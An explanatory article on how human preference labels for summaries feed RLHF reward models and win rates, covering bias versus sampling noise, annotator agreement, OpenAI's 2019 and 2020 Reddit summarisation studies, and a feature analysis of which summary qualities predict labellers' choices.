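# Human preference labels for summaries and sample size in alignment evaluation

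## What a preference label records and what a win rate estimates

Developers long trained models to summarise documents by imitating summaries that people had written. They scored the results with measures such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a model's output shares with a human summary. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, described both practices as rough proxies for quality. To get a more direct signal, they showed people two summaries of the same text, asked which was better, and trained a model on the answers. A preference label is the record of one such choice. This kind of training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has since become a standard step in building large language models. Developers also use these choices to evaluate the trained model. Its win rate is the share of documents on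 which people prefer its output to a rival's.

A win rate can mislead in two ways. People may prefer a summary that reads well to one that is true to the document, in which case both training and evaluation reward good writing over accuracy. Or the win rate may be based on so few documents that a different sample would have changed the result. Collecting more documents helps only with the second problem.

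### From one document to a win rate

Take an invented notice:

The Harbour Road library will close on 3 March so that builders can repair its roof. The council expects the work to take six weeks. Readers can return books at the Mill Street branch during the closure, and the council will charge no late fees.

Two summaries of it come back from a model:

> A. Library of Harbour Road, closing 3 March, for roof the repair, six weeks expected; books to Mill Street return, late fees none.
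>
> B. The Harbour Road library closes on 3 March for six months of roof repairs. Readers can return books at Mill Street without late fees.

A labeller reads a notice and two summaries of it, A and B, and picks B. The dataset entry contains the notice, both summaries, and a label marking B as the winner.

The next step is to train a reward model, a language model with an extra output that gives a document and summary a single score. For summaries A and B, the scores are r(A) and r(B). The model estimates the chance that a person prefers B as σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for B gives 73%. Training adjusts the model to make these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The library label slightly raises the scores of texts like B and lowers those of texts like A.

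The model that will write the summaries, called the policy, usually starts from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), that is, from imitating human-written summaries. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring output more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, so that the full reward for a summary y of a document x was

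$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares the summary's probability under the policy with its probability under the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards text unlike the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model.

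For the final measurement, the developers hold out some documents from training. For each document, a labeller chooses between the policy's summary and another summary, such as one from the SFT model or a human-written reference. If labellers prefer the policy's summary for 54 out of 100 documents, its win rate is 54%. A win rate of 50% would mean parity.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, write this quantity as an average:

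$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[\,p(\ell = 1 \mid x, y_0, y)\,\big]$$

The average runs over prompts x, outputs y of the model under test, and outputs y₀ of its opponent; ℓ = 1 means that the judge prefers y. The experimenter chooses the prompts, the model and the opponent, but nobody can directly set the probability that the judge prefers y, which depends on who judges and under what conditions. Zhang and Ranganath prove that any evaluation that rises with this probability, and weights prompts and outputs by how often they occur, must be a win rate or a version of one with the probabilities rescaled. This is a strong reason to report win rates when preferences are the target. But the proof takes the preferences as given, so it holds even if labellers miss an error in a summary, such as "six weeks" changed to "six months".

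### Four qualities in one choice

Summary B is fluent: it is grammatical and easy to read, which anyone can judge without seeing the notice. It is also unfaithful. A summary is faithful when everything in it has support in the source, and the notice gives no support for six months. Summary A is faithful and clumsy. A third summary brings in coverage, the share of the source's important information that survives:

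> C. The Harbour Road library will close on 3 March for roof repairs.

| Summary | Faithful | Fluent | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | all main points |
| B | no (wrong duration) | yes | all main points, one of them wrong |
| C | yes | yes | no duration, book returns or fees |

Factuality is a separate matter because it concerns whether a summary is true of the world, whatever the source says. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a news article about the London mayoral election that never mentions the year. One model's summary added "2016", which was correct, so the detail was factual but unfaithful. A summary can also be faithful but false, as it would be if the council had misprinted the closing date and the summary repeated the error. Researchers disagree on whether a summariser may add true background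 knowledge, though Maynez and colleagues would allow it.

Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, point out a practical advantage of faithfulness as a standard: it can be checked against the source document alone. They add that it is still often harder to measure than fluency because the checker has to compare meanings. Fluency is not a reliable substitute, since a fluent summary can be unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues had trained annotators examine summaries of 500 BBC articles, and more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained material that the article did not support. The systems dated from 2020 or earlier and were far weaker than current models, but their summaries already read smoothly and stayed on topic.

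A labeller who must pick one summary has to weigh several qualities against each other, and the label doesn't record how. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers six dimensions to consider, in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They cautioned labellers that there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading these off. Clarity ranks above accuracy, though "essence", meaning how well the summary represents the post, presumably covers the more serious errors.

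So a labeller could have come to prefer B over A in at least two ways. They may have noticed the wrong duration in B but decided that A was too garbled to be useful, or they may have missed the error. The reward model receives the same training example in both cases. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) make this criticism of overall scores in general. They expect the second case to be common because annotators look for shortcuts, and surface properties take less effort to judge than facts. A labeller can see that A is clumsy in one reading, but has to go back to the notice to catch the error in B.

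Rating each quality separately avoids merging them into a single preference label. Stiennon and colleagues also collected separate ratings, on seven-point scales for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Under their rubric, a summary with any unsupported statement, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. But they trained the reward model on labelers' choices between summaries, not on these ratings.

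### Bias and noise

Suppose a new model and an old one summarise the same documents. On 80% of documents the new model makes no error, and readers prefer its summary 60% of the time. On the other 20% it makes an error that the old model does not, and any reader who notices the error rejects the summary. Readers who check every claim against the source then give the new model a win rate of 48%, a narrow loss. If labellers instead miss half of the errors and judge those summaries as if they were sound, the win rate is 54%, and the new model appears to be an improvement.

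The gap of six points is systematic error, or bias: the labels favour something other than what the experimenter wants. It has nothing to do with luck, and a million documents would still give 54%. Random error, or noise, is the part that another draw of documents or annotators would change. With 100 documents the same labellers might well have returned 50% or 58%. In one line:

reported gain = true gain + bias + noise, and a larger prompt set shrinks only the noise.

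Earlier work on evaluation often treated human judgements as unbiased. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, called the average of human judgements the unbiased gold standard and attributed systematic bias to automatic metrics. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, made the same assumption by defining a system's true quality as the average score it would get from infinitely many human judgements. They then compared 17 summarisation systems in pairs, using 100 outputs from each. ROUGE scores and human judgements favoured different systems about 30% of the time, and nearly all of ROUGE's error was bias, which would remain even with an infinite test set.

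The human estimates in the same analysis had zero bias by definition. That definition is reasonable for learning what people prefer, but if the aim is a faithful summary, human choices are another imperfect measure, and their error has to be estimated.

### Agreement between annotators

Researchers usually defend the quality of their labels by reporting agreement. Raw or observed agreement is the fraction of items judged by two annotators on which they make the same choice. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data, and with the researchers on about 73%. On the subset with the most researcher labels, labellers matched researchers 77% of the time, and researchers matched each other 73%.

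Those figures need a baseline, because two people who choose between two summaries by tossing coins will agree half the time (Artstein and Poesio, 2008, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*). The usual correction subtracts chance agreement from observed agreement, then divides by the maximum possible gain over chance. For 72% agreement and two equally likely options, that is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.44.

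Much of the disagreement behaves like noise, and pooling labels reduces it. If every person, labeller or researcher, independently picked the more popular summary of a pair 83% of the time, two people would agree on 72% of pairs, and the majority vote of three labellers would match a single researcher on 78%. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement with researchers rose from 72% for one labeller to 77% for the majority of three, close to what this simple model predicts. But agreement doesn't show that the preferred summary is faithful, because the model would give the same rates if the more popular summary were always the unfaithful one.

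Agreement between labellers is limited evidence that their labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to witnesses, who may share a prejudice and both be wrong. If two labellers skim summary B and both miss the wrong duration, they agree perfectly. Hosking and colleagues found something similar in their data. Their crowdworkers reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64 on whether an output contained a factual error, which they consider good. In a second experiment, they carefully checked a subset of outputs themselves and found that crowdworkers had underestimated the rates of factual errors and unfaithful content. They concede that their own annotations are also imperfect. Still, averaging labels does not cancel out mistakes that annotators make in the same direction.

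### The standard error and the 95% interval

An experimenter can estimate noise, but not bias, from the results alone. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) assumes that the questions in an evaluation are a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. The experimenter wants the average score over that population but has only the average over the sample. The standard error is the typical distance between the two.

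In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives an example in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. The number of correct answers typically shifts by about 5 from one random set of 100 questions to the next, so a lead of 2 does not reliably show that the second model is better. This holds even if each model always gives the same answer when a question is repeated. Most language models do not, and Wang treats this variation as a second source of noise, which averaging over several answers can reduce.

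Labellers add their own variation to a preference evaluation. If a different person judges each prompt, using more prompts averages out that variation as well, but if the same four people judge every prompt, their shared quirks stay in the result no matter how many prompts they see.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. If an experimenter repeated the whole study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population value. Many published evaluations still omit the interval. The paper *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, says the literature has largely treated noisy estimates as exact measurements.

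In the invented comparison above, an observed win rate of 54% on 100 documents has a standard error of about 5 points and an interval from 44% to 64%, which is too wide to show which model people prefer. On 10,000 documents, the interval narrows to between 53% and 55%, but it estimates the win rate among labellers who miss half of the errors. Careful readers would have given a win rate of 48%, which is well outside that interval.

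## OpenAI's Reddit summary comparisons, 2019 to 2020

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI released the best-known public collection of preference labels for summaries in 2020, after an earlier attempt at the company had gone wrong. In that attempt, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a summariser on 60,000 human choices. Labellers preferred its output to summaries that people had written, but the researchers disagreed, and much of the 2020 design responds to that disagreement.

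### Smart copiers

Ziegler and colleagues started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and used two datasets. TL;DR (short for "too long; didn't read") contains Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. CNN/Daily Mail contains news articles with the highlights that the news sites published alongside them. Researchers call these existing summaries references.

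Labellers from the data company Scale AI saw a text with four summaries and picked the best. Under their short instructions, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that did not appear in the text. Labellers were not told to mark a summary down for copying.

The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Ziegler and colleagues called such models "smart copiers", and the model did show some skill in choosing what to copy. Across all Reddit posts, 28% of its summaries began with the post's first three words, but the figure fell to 0.2% for posts that opened with "hi", "hello" or something similar.

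OpenAI drew 1,024 texts from each collection and, for each text, took the majority choice of three labellers. The trained model beat the reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Lead-3, a much cruder method that just repeats the first three sentences of the text, beat them on 97% and 89%. It also beat the trained model on both collections.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers found the references accurate and thought they captured the overall message better. The researchers attributed the result to labellers wanting to work quickly, which they could do by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". With 1,024 texts, the standard error of a win rate is at most 1.6 points, so chance variation in the sample of texts cannot explain a score of 96%. If the researchers were right about the references,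 nearly all of that lead was due to bias.

The labellers' rule was reasonable for judging faithfulness, though. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement in it.

| Model | Accurate on Reddit | Accurate on news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no further training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| SFT | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
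| SFT, then RLHF | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| RLHF only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Thirty Reddit posts are enough to distinguish the most accurate model from the least accurate. The 95% interval for the share of accurate summaries is about 70% to 95% for the RLHF-only model and about 14% to 44% for the SFT model. The RLHF-only model copied sentences, which usually stay true, while the SFT model paraphrased badly, often swapping names or joining parts of different sentences.

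The third row is worrying because the model's accuracy hardly rose, from 8 to 11 on Reddit and from 19 to 20 on news, even though it also trained on 60,000 labels. This model started from SFT and kept paraphrasing. Samples this small could hide a moderate gain, but the pattern is what one would expect if labellers checked for copying rather than truth. Such labels would keep a model accurate while it copies but help it little when it paraphrases.

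The team collected labels "online", sending out fresh summaries throughout training and getting labels back in about 30 minutes. This made drops in label quality hard to notice, and the team often found out only after a training run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues also warned that it was "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose choices had trained it, because the model may have learned that group's quirks.

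Ziegler and colleagues found that on Reddit, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 for only 40% of posts. That is more than six standard errors below parity, so a fresh set of posts would probably have given the same result. They nevertheless suspected noise, because training runs vary considerably and are expensive to repeat with human labellers. Testing on more posts would not reduce this noise, since every post tests the same two trained models.

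### How the 2020 team collected labels

Stiennon and colleagues gave up online collection. They sent labellers large batches of comparisons, retrained on everything gathered so far, and repeated the cycle. They also had labellers choose between two summaries instead of four.

The bigger change was in how OpenAI treated its labellers. It hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. A labeller paid hourly has less to gain from a quick rule such as choosing whichever summary copies from the post.

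Before writing the instructions, the researchers did many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few early labellers. New recruits then went through paid training on a shared set of examples. On some of these, they got immediate feedback showing which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept recruits who met minimum thresholds for speed and agreement with the researchers, and later dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room, and some had video calls with the researchers to discuss disagreements.

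Before each comparison, labellers also read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they took them to mean. Stiennon and colleagues wanted this step to expose ambiguities that a reader who already knows the post would not notice. It may also have helped labellers catch errors. A labeller who reads summary B of the library notice and writes "closed for six months" can later check that claim against the notice's "six weeks". After this step, the labeller compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale that ran from confidence in one to confidence in the other.

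All the training comparisons came from Reddit. The team filtered about three million posts down to 123,169, keeping those with a reference summary of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). About two thirds of these posts are about relationships. No post is longer than 512 tokens, so a labeller could reread the whole source in a couple of minutes. Errors are much easier to catch this way than in a summary of a long report, so the labels probably show how much attention people pay to faithfulness when conditions are fairly good.

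The public release holds 64,832 comparisons. About 28,000 of them compare a model's summary with the one the poster wrote, and the rest compare two model summaries. The team had no systematic plan for which models to include and chose what seemed best at the time. Later researchers trained other models on the same labels, so these contractors' habits have influenced more than one system.

### What the instructions meant by accuracy

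In the written instructions, the wording of the accuracy item may matter as much as its rank below clarity. The item reads, "does the summary contain the same information as the longer post?" Labelers could easily take this as a question about coverage. If they did, summary C of the library notice, which is faithful but short on detail, could do worse than summary B, which gives the wrong duration.

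The same team defined accuracy much more precisely when it asked for separate ratings. In those ratings, an accurate summary adds nothing that is not in the post, does not mix people up and does not mislead. The 2019 instructions had also named unsupported information as a fault. The instructions for the comparisons that trained the reward model therefore described accuracy more loosely than either. However, Stiennon and colleagues printed only an excerpt of those instructions, and they expected labellers to learn the finer points from practice and feedback. They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. A labeller who had absorbed that standard would mark B down heavily, because its reader would expect the library to stay shut for months.

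In one published sample, a summary scored well overall despite an unsupported claim. An 18-year-old asks Reddit whether the girl he has been seeing considers it a relationship. His own summary says that their feelings were "obviously mutual", which the post does not support. The summary received 4 out of 7 for accuracy, the score for a substantial unsupported statement, but 7 for coverage and 6 overall. A copy of the post's title received 7 for accuracy, 2 for coverage and 2 overall. This is a single post, but Stiennon and colleagues found the same link between coverage and overall score across their models. A later factor analysis of the data examined what drives the choices between summaries.

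### How far labellers agreed

The two projects used different numbers of options, so their raw agreement rates are not comparable. Two people choosing at random among four summaries agree 25% of the time. The last column gives the rates after the correction for chance agreement, which again treats every option as equally likely.

| Pairing | Options | Raw agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
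| 2019: labeller and researcher | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| 2019: two labellers | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| 2019: two researchers | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| 2020: labeller and researcher, best-studied subset | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| 2020: two researchers, same subset | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2020: two labellers, training data | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| 2020: most common choice of three labellers, and researcher | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |

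Researchers agreed with each other about as well in 2020 as in 2019, but agreement between labellers and researchers improved greatly, which suggests that the hiring and training worked. Some of the improvement may have other causes, since the summaries came from different models and the 2020 team left out comparisons where either person was indifferent. The 2019 figure for labellers and researchers is also uncertain, because Ziegler and colleagues give 38% in their appendix but 46% in the main text. Corrected for chance, the higher figure would be 0.28, still far below the 2020 figure of 0.54.

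The 77% for single labellers covers only comparisons between two summaries by the same 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model. Over the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimate that labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time. For summaries by that SFT model, two labellers agreed with each other only 69% of the time, or 0.37 after correction for chance. The 77% doesn't show that labellers were more reliable than researchers, who agreed with each other 73% of the time, because the standard errors are 2 and 4 points and the difference could easily be chance.

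The labellers had also studied the researchers' answers in training and kept their jobs partly by matching them. High agreement therefore shows that they had learned the researchers' standard, including any blind spots in it. Agreement among the researchers themselves was between 65% and 80%, but rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons with each other. Discussion may have revealed details they had missed, or it may have just led colleagues to agree.

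Labellers seem to agree less as summaries improve. They agreed 71% of the time when comparing two summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, but 60% of the time when comparing two by the RLHF model of the same size, or 0.21 after correcting for chance agreement. The 60% figure has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the drop may be partly due to chance, but two good summaries do give labellers fewer differences to judge by. Pooling three labels per comparison would have helped, but the team usually collected only one because it preferred to cover more comparisons.

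### The wedding dress

Stiennon and colleagues printed one comparison in which one summary is more accurate and the other covers more of the post. The post is about a woman planning her wedding who is due to look at dresses on Friday. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears that trying on dresses will make her cry about not having a mother. She also worries about offending her future mother-in-law, who is coming along. She is having trouble with her bridesmaids too, because her best friend lives far away and her sister expects to be maid of honour although they aren't close.

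In Summary A, the poster doubts whether to try on wedding dresses and whether her bridal party can get things done. In Summary B, she expects to become "a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers judged A inaccurate because she never says she has doubts about trying on dresses. They judged B entirely accurate but thought it missed the essence of the post. Four labellers chose A and three chose B.

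To show the trade-off, the team picked this case from ten on which labellers had split almost evenly, so it doesn't indicate how often labellers prefer the less accurate summary. The vote of four to three was also nearly even. The example still illustrates the risk of relying on a single label. The instructions put essence first, so a labeller could have followed them and chosen A. If the team had collected only one label here, as it did for most comparisons, the dataset would more likely than not have recorded the inaccurate summary as the winner, with no sign of disagreement.

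The example also shows how fine a judgement of faithfulness can be. The woman is anxious about the dresses, but A says she is unsure whether to try them on. B is slightly wrong too, because it says she expects to cry when she only worries that she might. The researchers accepted B's wording, though another pair of readers might have judged these details differently. Both errors are much smaller than changing six weeks to six months.

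### Evidence that the labels reward faithfulness

In separate ratings collected by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers rated the RLHF models above the SFT models on all four scales, including accuracy, with the clearest gain in coverage. The gain in accuracy suggests that the preference labels reflected faithfulness to some degree, since training on labels that ignored it should not have made summaries more accurate.

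Copying does not explain the result this time. The researchers measured the share of a summary's word pairs that also appear, in the same order, in the post. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, this share was 46% after RLHF and 49% after SFT alone. The larger RLHF model became more accurate while copying slightly less, which had not happened with the 2019 labels.

One weakness of the ratings is that they also came from labellers. Someone who overlooks an error when choosing between summaries may overlook it again when rating them, although being asked directly about accuracy at least prompts them to check. OpenAI acknowledged that the models could still write inaccurate summaries.

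One test of the reward models avoids this weakness because the researchers created the errors and knew where they were. They reversed the roles of people in summaries, so that, for example, "my sister lied to my boyfriend" would become "my boyfriend lied to my sister". The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the original higher in 92.9% of cases, and the one with 6.7 billion did so in 97.2%. The two versions have almost the same words and the same length, so a preference for long or polished text could not explain these results.

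The role-reversal result is the study's best evidence that a model trained on these labels can tell a faithful summary from an unfaithful one, but it does not establish that the ability came from the labels. Each reward model began as an SFT summariser, which had already learned to predict summaries from posts and might have assigned reversed roles a low probability before any training on preference labels. Stiennon and colleagues report no role-reversal score for the SFT models, so the contribution of the labels is unknown. Reversed roles are also an obvious error, and some of the altered summaries may have sounded odd even to someone who had not read the post.

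Smaller changes gave weaker results. Labellers made minimal edits to improve existing summaries, and other labellers, who did not know which version was new, chose the edited one 84.1% of the time. The two reward models scored it higher in 79.4% and 82.8% of cases. Many edits concerned style or coverage, but some changed the facts. One replaced "I don't like her" with "I still like her", and the score rose by 0.64, which under the logistic formula means a predicted 65% chance that a person prefers the corrected version. The edit reversed the meaning but gave the summary only a modest advantage, which some other merit in the wrong version could outweigh. In another summary, about a friend who smashed the poster's phone, the score fell by 0.64 when an editor corrected "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone".

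The researchers also found that the smaller reward model often gave higher scores to summaries with an invented detail. They took summaries of posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" at the end. The smaller model scored the original higher only 34% of the time, compared with 75% for the larger one. The smaller model had probably learned a pattern from the rest of the data, where posts about relationships often end in a request for advice, so a summary that ends with one is usually right.

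### Length and the first three sentences

Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the RLHF models learned to write close to the maximum length. To estimate the effect of length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labeller's choice from the source of each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. For summaries of equal length, where that logarithm is zero, the larger RLHF model's estimated win rate against the references was 65%, down from 70%. Length also explained about a third of its advantage over the SFT model of the same size.

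Whether those five points are bias depends on what the experimenter wants. A longer summary can cover more of the post, so a reader may be right to prefer it. When both summaries came from the larger SFT model, labellers chose the longer one 57% of the time, not far above chance.

The reward model exaggerated the preference for longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people chose the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. This is a problem for faithfulness because the simplest way to repair an unfaithful summary is to delete the false statement, and a model trained against this reward model would be rewarded too little for doing so.

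When the team tried its models on CNN/Daily Mail, labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article (lead-3) to the reference summary, as in 2019. The average scores were 6.23 and 5.54 on the seven-point scale. Lead-3 summaries were about 50% longer, but adjusting for length only lowered their score to 5.68, still slightly above the reference summaries.

The researchers reviewed the labellers' judgements to check for a mistake. In 20 of 143 cases, labellers had rated lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference, and these cases accounted for most of the gap. Thirteen of the 20 references left out a key point, often because the highlights were written for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that was not in the article. In one published sample, the article is about a Dutch firm that hired pole-dancing robots for a London event. The reference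 describes the robots as made of old car parts, with CCTV cameras for heads, but omits the firm and the event. A labeller rated the reference 3 overall and the article's opening sentences 7.

This time the researchers agreed with the labellers, who had followed the rubric in marking references down for unsupported statements. The finding also casts some doubt on the 2019 complaint. Ziegler's labellers may well have used copying as a shortcut, but on news articles some of the references they rejected probably deserved rejection. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that it may be a mistake to treat the highlights as reference summaries. A high win rate against them can partly reflect errors in the references.

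## Which features of a summary predict the labellers' choice

OpenAI's contractors recorded which summary they preferred and how confident they were, but not why. One way to infer their reasons is to describe the summaries in detail and look for what the preferred ones have in common. Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) did this in *DecipherPref* for 5,000 of the Reddit comparisons, using GPT-4 to help.

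### From summaries to features

GPT-4 first broke each summary into atomic facts, which are statements too small to split further. For example, a sentence saying that a footballer might join either of two clubs contains two facts, one for each club. GPT-4 then compared every fact with the post. Hu and colleagues called a fact a hallucination if it contradicted the post or added a detail not in it, so they were checking faithfulness rather than factuality. They sorted the summaries into those with none, one, two, or more than two hallucinations. They also marked any summary with a hallucination about a place, time, possession or quantity, because such errors can seriously mislead a reader.

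GPT-4 judged whether each fact concerned the main subject of the post. It also answered four yes-or-no questions about the whole summary: whether it was fluent, was unambiguous, matched the post's style, and had the same intent as the post, such as asking for advice. Simpler programs measured length, reuse of the post's text, and the proportions of new and complex words, and sorted each measurement into four bands. There were 37 features in total.

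### Features as players in a league

The Bradley-Terry model ranks sports players from the results of their matches. Each player i has a strength p, and the chance that i beats j is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

If a player's chance of winning is their share of the two players' combined strength, a player three times as strong as an opponent should win 75% of their matches. The reward model for the library notice applied the same formula to summaries. If a summary's strength is e raised to the power of its score r, the fraction of comparisons that summary B should win against summary A is σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ is the logistic function.

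Hu and colleagues treated each preference label as a set of matches between features. When labellers preferred one summary, each feature found only in that summary counted as beating each feature found only in the other. They ignored features that both summaries shared. In one pair they print, about a computer science graduate looking for work, one summary has seven features of its own and the other has eight, so a single label produces 56 matches.

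Suppose summary A of the library notice is faithful but garbled, summary B reads well but turns six weeks into six months, and a labeller prefers B. Leaving length and wording aside, four features apply only to B: it is fluent, it is unambiguous, it has one hallucinated fact, and it has an error about time. Only A has no hallucinated facts. The label then counts as a win over "no hallucinated facts" for each of B's four features, including the two that describe its mistake.

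To fit the model, a program starts with arbitrary strengths and corrects them in rounds. In each round, it multiplies each feature's strength by the ratio of the feature's actual wins to the wins predicted by the current strengths, then rescales the strengths to sum to 1. If a feature has 60 wins and 50 predicted wins, its strength rises by a fifth before the rescaling.

### Many false facts and one false fact

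The first column of the table gives estimates from the 5,000 choices. Hu and colleagues also built 2,058 pairs for Reddit posts and 1,254 pairs for news articles from the contractors' seven-point ratings of overall quality. The average strength across the 37 features is about .027.

| Feature | Reddit choices | Reddit ratings | News ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the source's intent | .0742 | .0915 | .0750 |
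| Unambiguous | .0591 | .0798 | .0549 |
| Fluent | .0428 | .0577 | below .0296 |
| No hallucinated fact | .0377 | .0310 | .0296 |
| Longest quarter, in characters | .0335 | .0343 | .0875 |
| Two hallucinated facts | .0142 | .0105 | .0101 |
| Shortest quarter, in characters | .0139 | .0094 | .0053 |
| More than two hallucinated facts | .0067 | .0107 | .0063 |

In the Reddit choices, "no hallucinated fact" has a 47% chance of beating "fluent" (.0377 / (.0377 + .0428) = 0.47). It has an 85% chance of beating "more than two hallucinated facts", the weakest feature, so labellers did penalise summaries with several hallucinated facts.

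A single false fact seems to have counted against a summary much less. It was among neither the ten most favoured features nor the ten least favoured, so its strength is between .0171 and .0316, and "no hallucinated fact" would beat it between 54% and 69% of the time. Errors about places, times, possessions or quantities seem to count against a summary more. Their strength is .0160, and they would beat "no hallucinated fact" 30% of the time. The six months in summary B is one such error. But a summary with many false facts is also more likely to contain one about a time or a place, so this estimate partly reflects the number of errors.

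The strongest feature, matching the post's intent, has a 66% chance of winning against "no hallucinated fact". OpenAI's instructions listed purpose among the things to consider, and someone who posts on Reddit for advice presumably wants the summary to ask for it. A reward model can learn this preference too crudely. Stiennon and colleagues found that their smaller model often scored a summary higher when it included an invented "What should I do?"

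The ratings suggest that the balance between features depends on the task. On Reddit, "no hallucinated fact" has only a 35% chance of being favoured over "fluent" when the pairs come from ratings. For news, fluency is not among the ten most favoured features, and being in the longest quarter of summaries is favoured over having no hallucinated facts 75% of the time. This preference for length could lead labellers to choose a long summary with an error over a short one without any.

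### Credit for features that nobody noticed

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that treating a labeller's choice as a preference for every feature of the winning summary is a strong assumption. Suppose labellers choose summaries on fluency alone. If the more fluent summary is the only faithful one in 30% of pairs, and the less fluent one is the only faithful one in 10%, then faithful summaries beat unfaithful ones three times out of four. "No hallucinated fact" would look like a popular feature even though the labellers didn't check any facts.

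Good qualities tended to occur together in the Reddit data. Summaries that GPT-4 judged fluent, unambiguous and close to the post in style and intent were also more likely to be free of hallucinations. Some of the predictive strength of "no hallucinated fact" may therefore come from good writing, and some of the strength of "fluent" may come from accuracy. Hu and colleagues tested the model by adding meaningless random features, and none ranked among the most or least favoured. This suggests that the model does not mistake noise for a strong preference. But because random features are unrelated to quality, the test can't show whether the model attributes the effect of one real quality to another.

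The comparison between fluency and faithfulness is also uneven. Hallucination has four levels, each with its own strength, while fluency is a single feature, either present or absent. Without a "not fluent" player, the model has no losses that would show how heavily labellers penalised bad writing. If both summaries are fluent, the feature cancels and the pair adds nothing to fluency's wins or losses. This probably happens often with summaries from capable language models.

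GPT-4's mistakes may explain part of the labellers' apparent tolerance for one false fact. In a small manual check, it detected hallucinations with 89% accuracy. If this rate applies to each fact separately, whether true or false, a faithful summary with five facts would have only a 56% chance of being classed as faithful and a 35% chance of being classed as having one hallucination. The one-hallucination class would then contain many faithful summaries, and their wins would make a single false fact look harmless. The finding about gross fabrication is more reliable, because GPT-4 would rarely make the three such mistakes needed to put a short faithful summary in the class with more than two hallucinations.

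Hu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the strengths. Each label produces many matches that all depend on the same human decision, so the uncertainty is much larger than it would be if the matches were independent. Hu and colleagues also count every choice equally, although labellers called the winner only "possibly" better in 26% of the pairs. A small gap such as 47% against 53% is weak evidence that labellers put fluency first.

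### Pairs in which the two qualities conflict

A more direct test would keep only the pairs in which an unfaithful summary reads better than a faithful one, like A and B of the library notice, and count how often labellers choose the faithful summary. They would choose it every time if they cared only about faithfulness, and never if they cared only about fluency.

The judgements that sort the pairs have to be independent of the labellers' original choices. People who check every claim against the post should decide which summary is faithful, and people who have never seen the post should decide which reads better. The researcher also needs a baseline, which is how often the faithful summary wins when the two read equally well. If it won 75% of those pairs and 45% of the pairs in which the other summary read better, the other summary's better writing would have lowered its win rate by 30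 percentage points. Pairs of the second kind may be uncommon, and a share near 50% from 100 of them has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the researcher might have to sort thousands of comparisons to find enough.

The DecipherPref method already collects something close to this count. It drops features that both summaries share, so it compares "no hallucinated fact" with "fluent" only when one summary is faithful but not fluent and the other is fluent but not faithful. Every such comparison is therefore a conflicting pair by GPT-4's judgement. The 47%, however, is predicted from how each feature fared against all the others. The actual result of the direct comparisons could be different, and Hu and colleagues report only the fitted strengths.

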